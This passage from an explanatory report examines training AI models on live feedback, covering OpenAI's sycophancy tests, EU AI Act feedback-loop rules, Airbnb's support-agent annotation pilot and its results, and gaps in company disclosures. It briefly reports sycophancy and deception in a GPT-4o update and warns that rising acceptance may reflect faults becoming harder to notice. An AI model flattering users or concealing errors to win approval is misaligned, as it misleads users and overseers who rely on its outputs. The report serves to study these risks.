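OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said that problems such as deception or a bad change in personality could now block a release on testers' judgement alone, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

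### The legal rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate or minimise the risk that biased outputs shape the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. For example, the developer of a lending model that learns only from the loans it approves would have to address the resulting bias.

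The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An amending law known as the digital omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, except for changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment. A company that wanted to update such a system every five hours would therefore need to describe in advance how live training could change it.

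### Airbnb's support agents

Airbnb's pilot is much closer to professional review, because support agents judged the model's drafts as part of their normal work. Zhao and colleagues ran it on a US customer messaging channel where replies were due within hours, which gave the 40 agents time to annotate. The agents also judged the model's sources and identified information it had lacked.

Airbnb used Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), not reinforcement learning, to train the model that writes replies. Like DPO, ORPO learns from pairs of texts, but it needs no reference model. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred text, so it resembles the early ensemble that Misra and colleagues tested. The training data was half new and half old. Airbnb separately retrained the two models that find and rank documents.

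The table compares the original system with systems that Airbnb retrained on offline annotations and on the agents' live ones. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents among the 75 retrieved | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
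| Overlap with the documents an agent would cite | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live annotations gave the best result on every measure, but offline annotations produced more than half as much improvement in helpfulness and correctness. The comparison may favour live annotations because the test cases also came from the live pilot. Even the best system cited very different documents from those the agents would have chosen.

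In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Agents' adoption rate rose by 4.5%, though Zhao and colleagues give no confidence interval for that figure. The increase seems modest next to the preference result, but an agent may prefer one of two drafts and still write her own reply.

A smaller experiment suggests that whether an agent adopts a reply provides information that preferences don't. Training on strong preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only the strong preferences where the agent had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Agents were apparently more careful about a reply's source when they had to send it to a customer. This is some of the best evidence that a professional's approval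 is worth using for training, although Zhao and colleagues used it as a filter, not as a reward.

Many of the annotations were unnecessary. A language model removed 34.5% of the examples for training the reply writer because they were inconsistent or didn't follow the instructions. The citation score was 0.131 with this filter and 0.112 without it. Correctness was the same, and the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant.

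The annotations also took almost six minutes per case, adding the median times for the four steps, or about an hour a day for an agent who annotates 11 cases. Zhao et al. nevertheless report that the annotating agents were about as productive as their colleagues. In a further test on about 2,000 cases, agents could do most of the annotation after replying to the customer without losing accuracy. The exception was identifying missing information, where the agreement score fell from 76.5% when agents did it immediately to 63.9% when they waited.

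The pilot was short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that agents could tire of annotating over a longer period. The system cut retraining time from three months to weeks. That is still far slower than Cursor's five hours, but verdicts arrive slowly through a review queue, and Airbnb got measurable gains from only about 5,000 cases.

### What companies leave out

These reports contain evidence that laboratory experiments cannot supply, but companies choose what to publish. Cursor has not released Composer's reward function or said how many updates failed its tests. OpenAI did not report how much ratings changed during its A/B test, and Meta withheld the underlying figures for the ten versions it used to check its reward model. Failed attempts at live training probably go unreported unless the failure is public, as it was with the GPT-4o update.

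Most of the reports also lack an independent check of the outputs that people accepted. An edit that stays in a programmer's code may contain an undetected bug, and a message that a user marked with a heart may contain a false claim. Airbnb had agents check whether replies were correct, and Meta and OpenAI ran separate safety tests. But none of the companies reports carefully rechecking a random sample of accepted outputs before and after training, so higher acceptance could mean that the outputs improved or that their faults became harder to notice.

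Users also differ from appointed reviewers. A programmer who accepts a suggestion has to work with the code, which gives her a reason to check it. Someone who sends a heart to a chatbot has no such reason and may be responding to its kind tone. Of the people who gave feedback in these reports, only Airbnb's agents had to apply a company's policy, as a refund reviewer does. But they chose between suggestions for their own replies, whereas a refund reviewer judges only the drafts that a rule has escalated.
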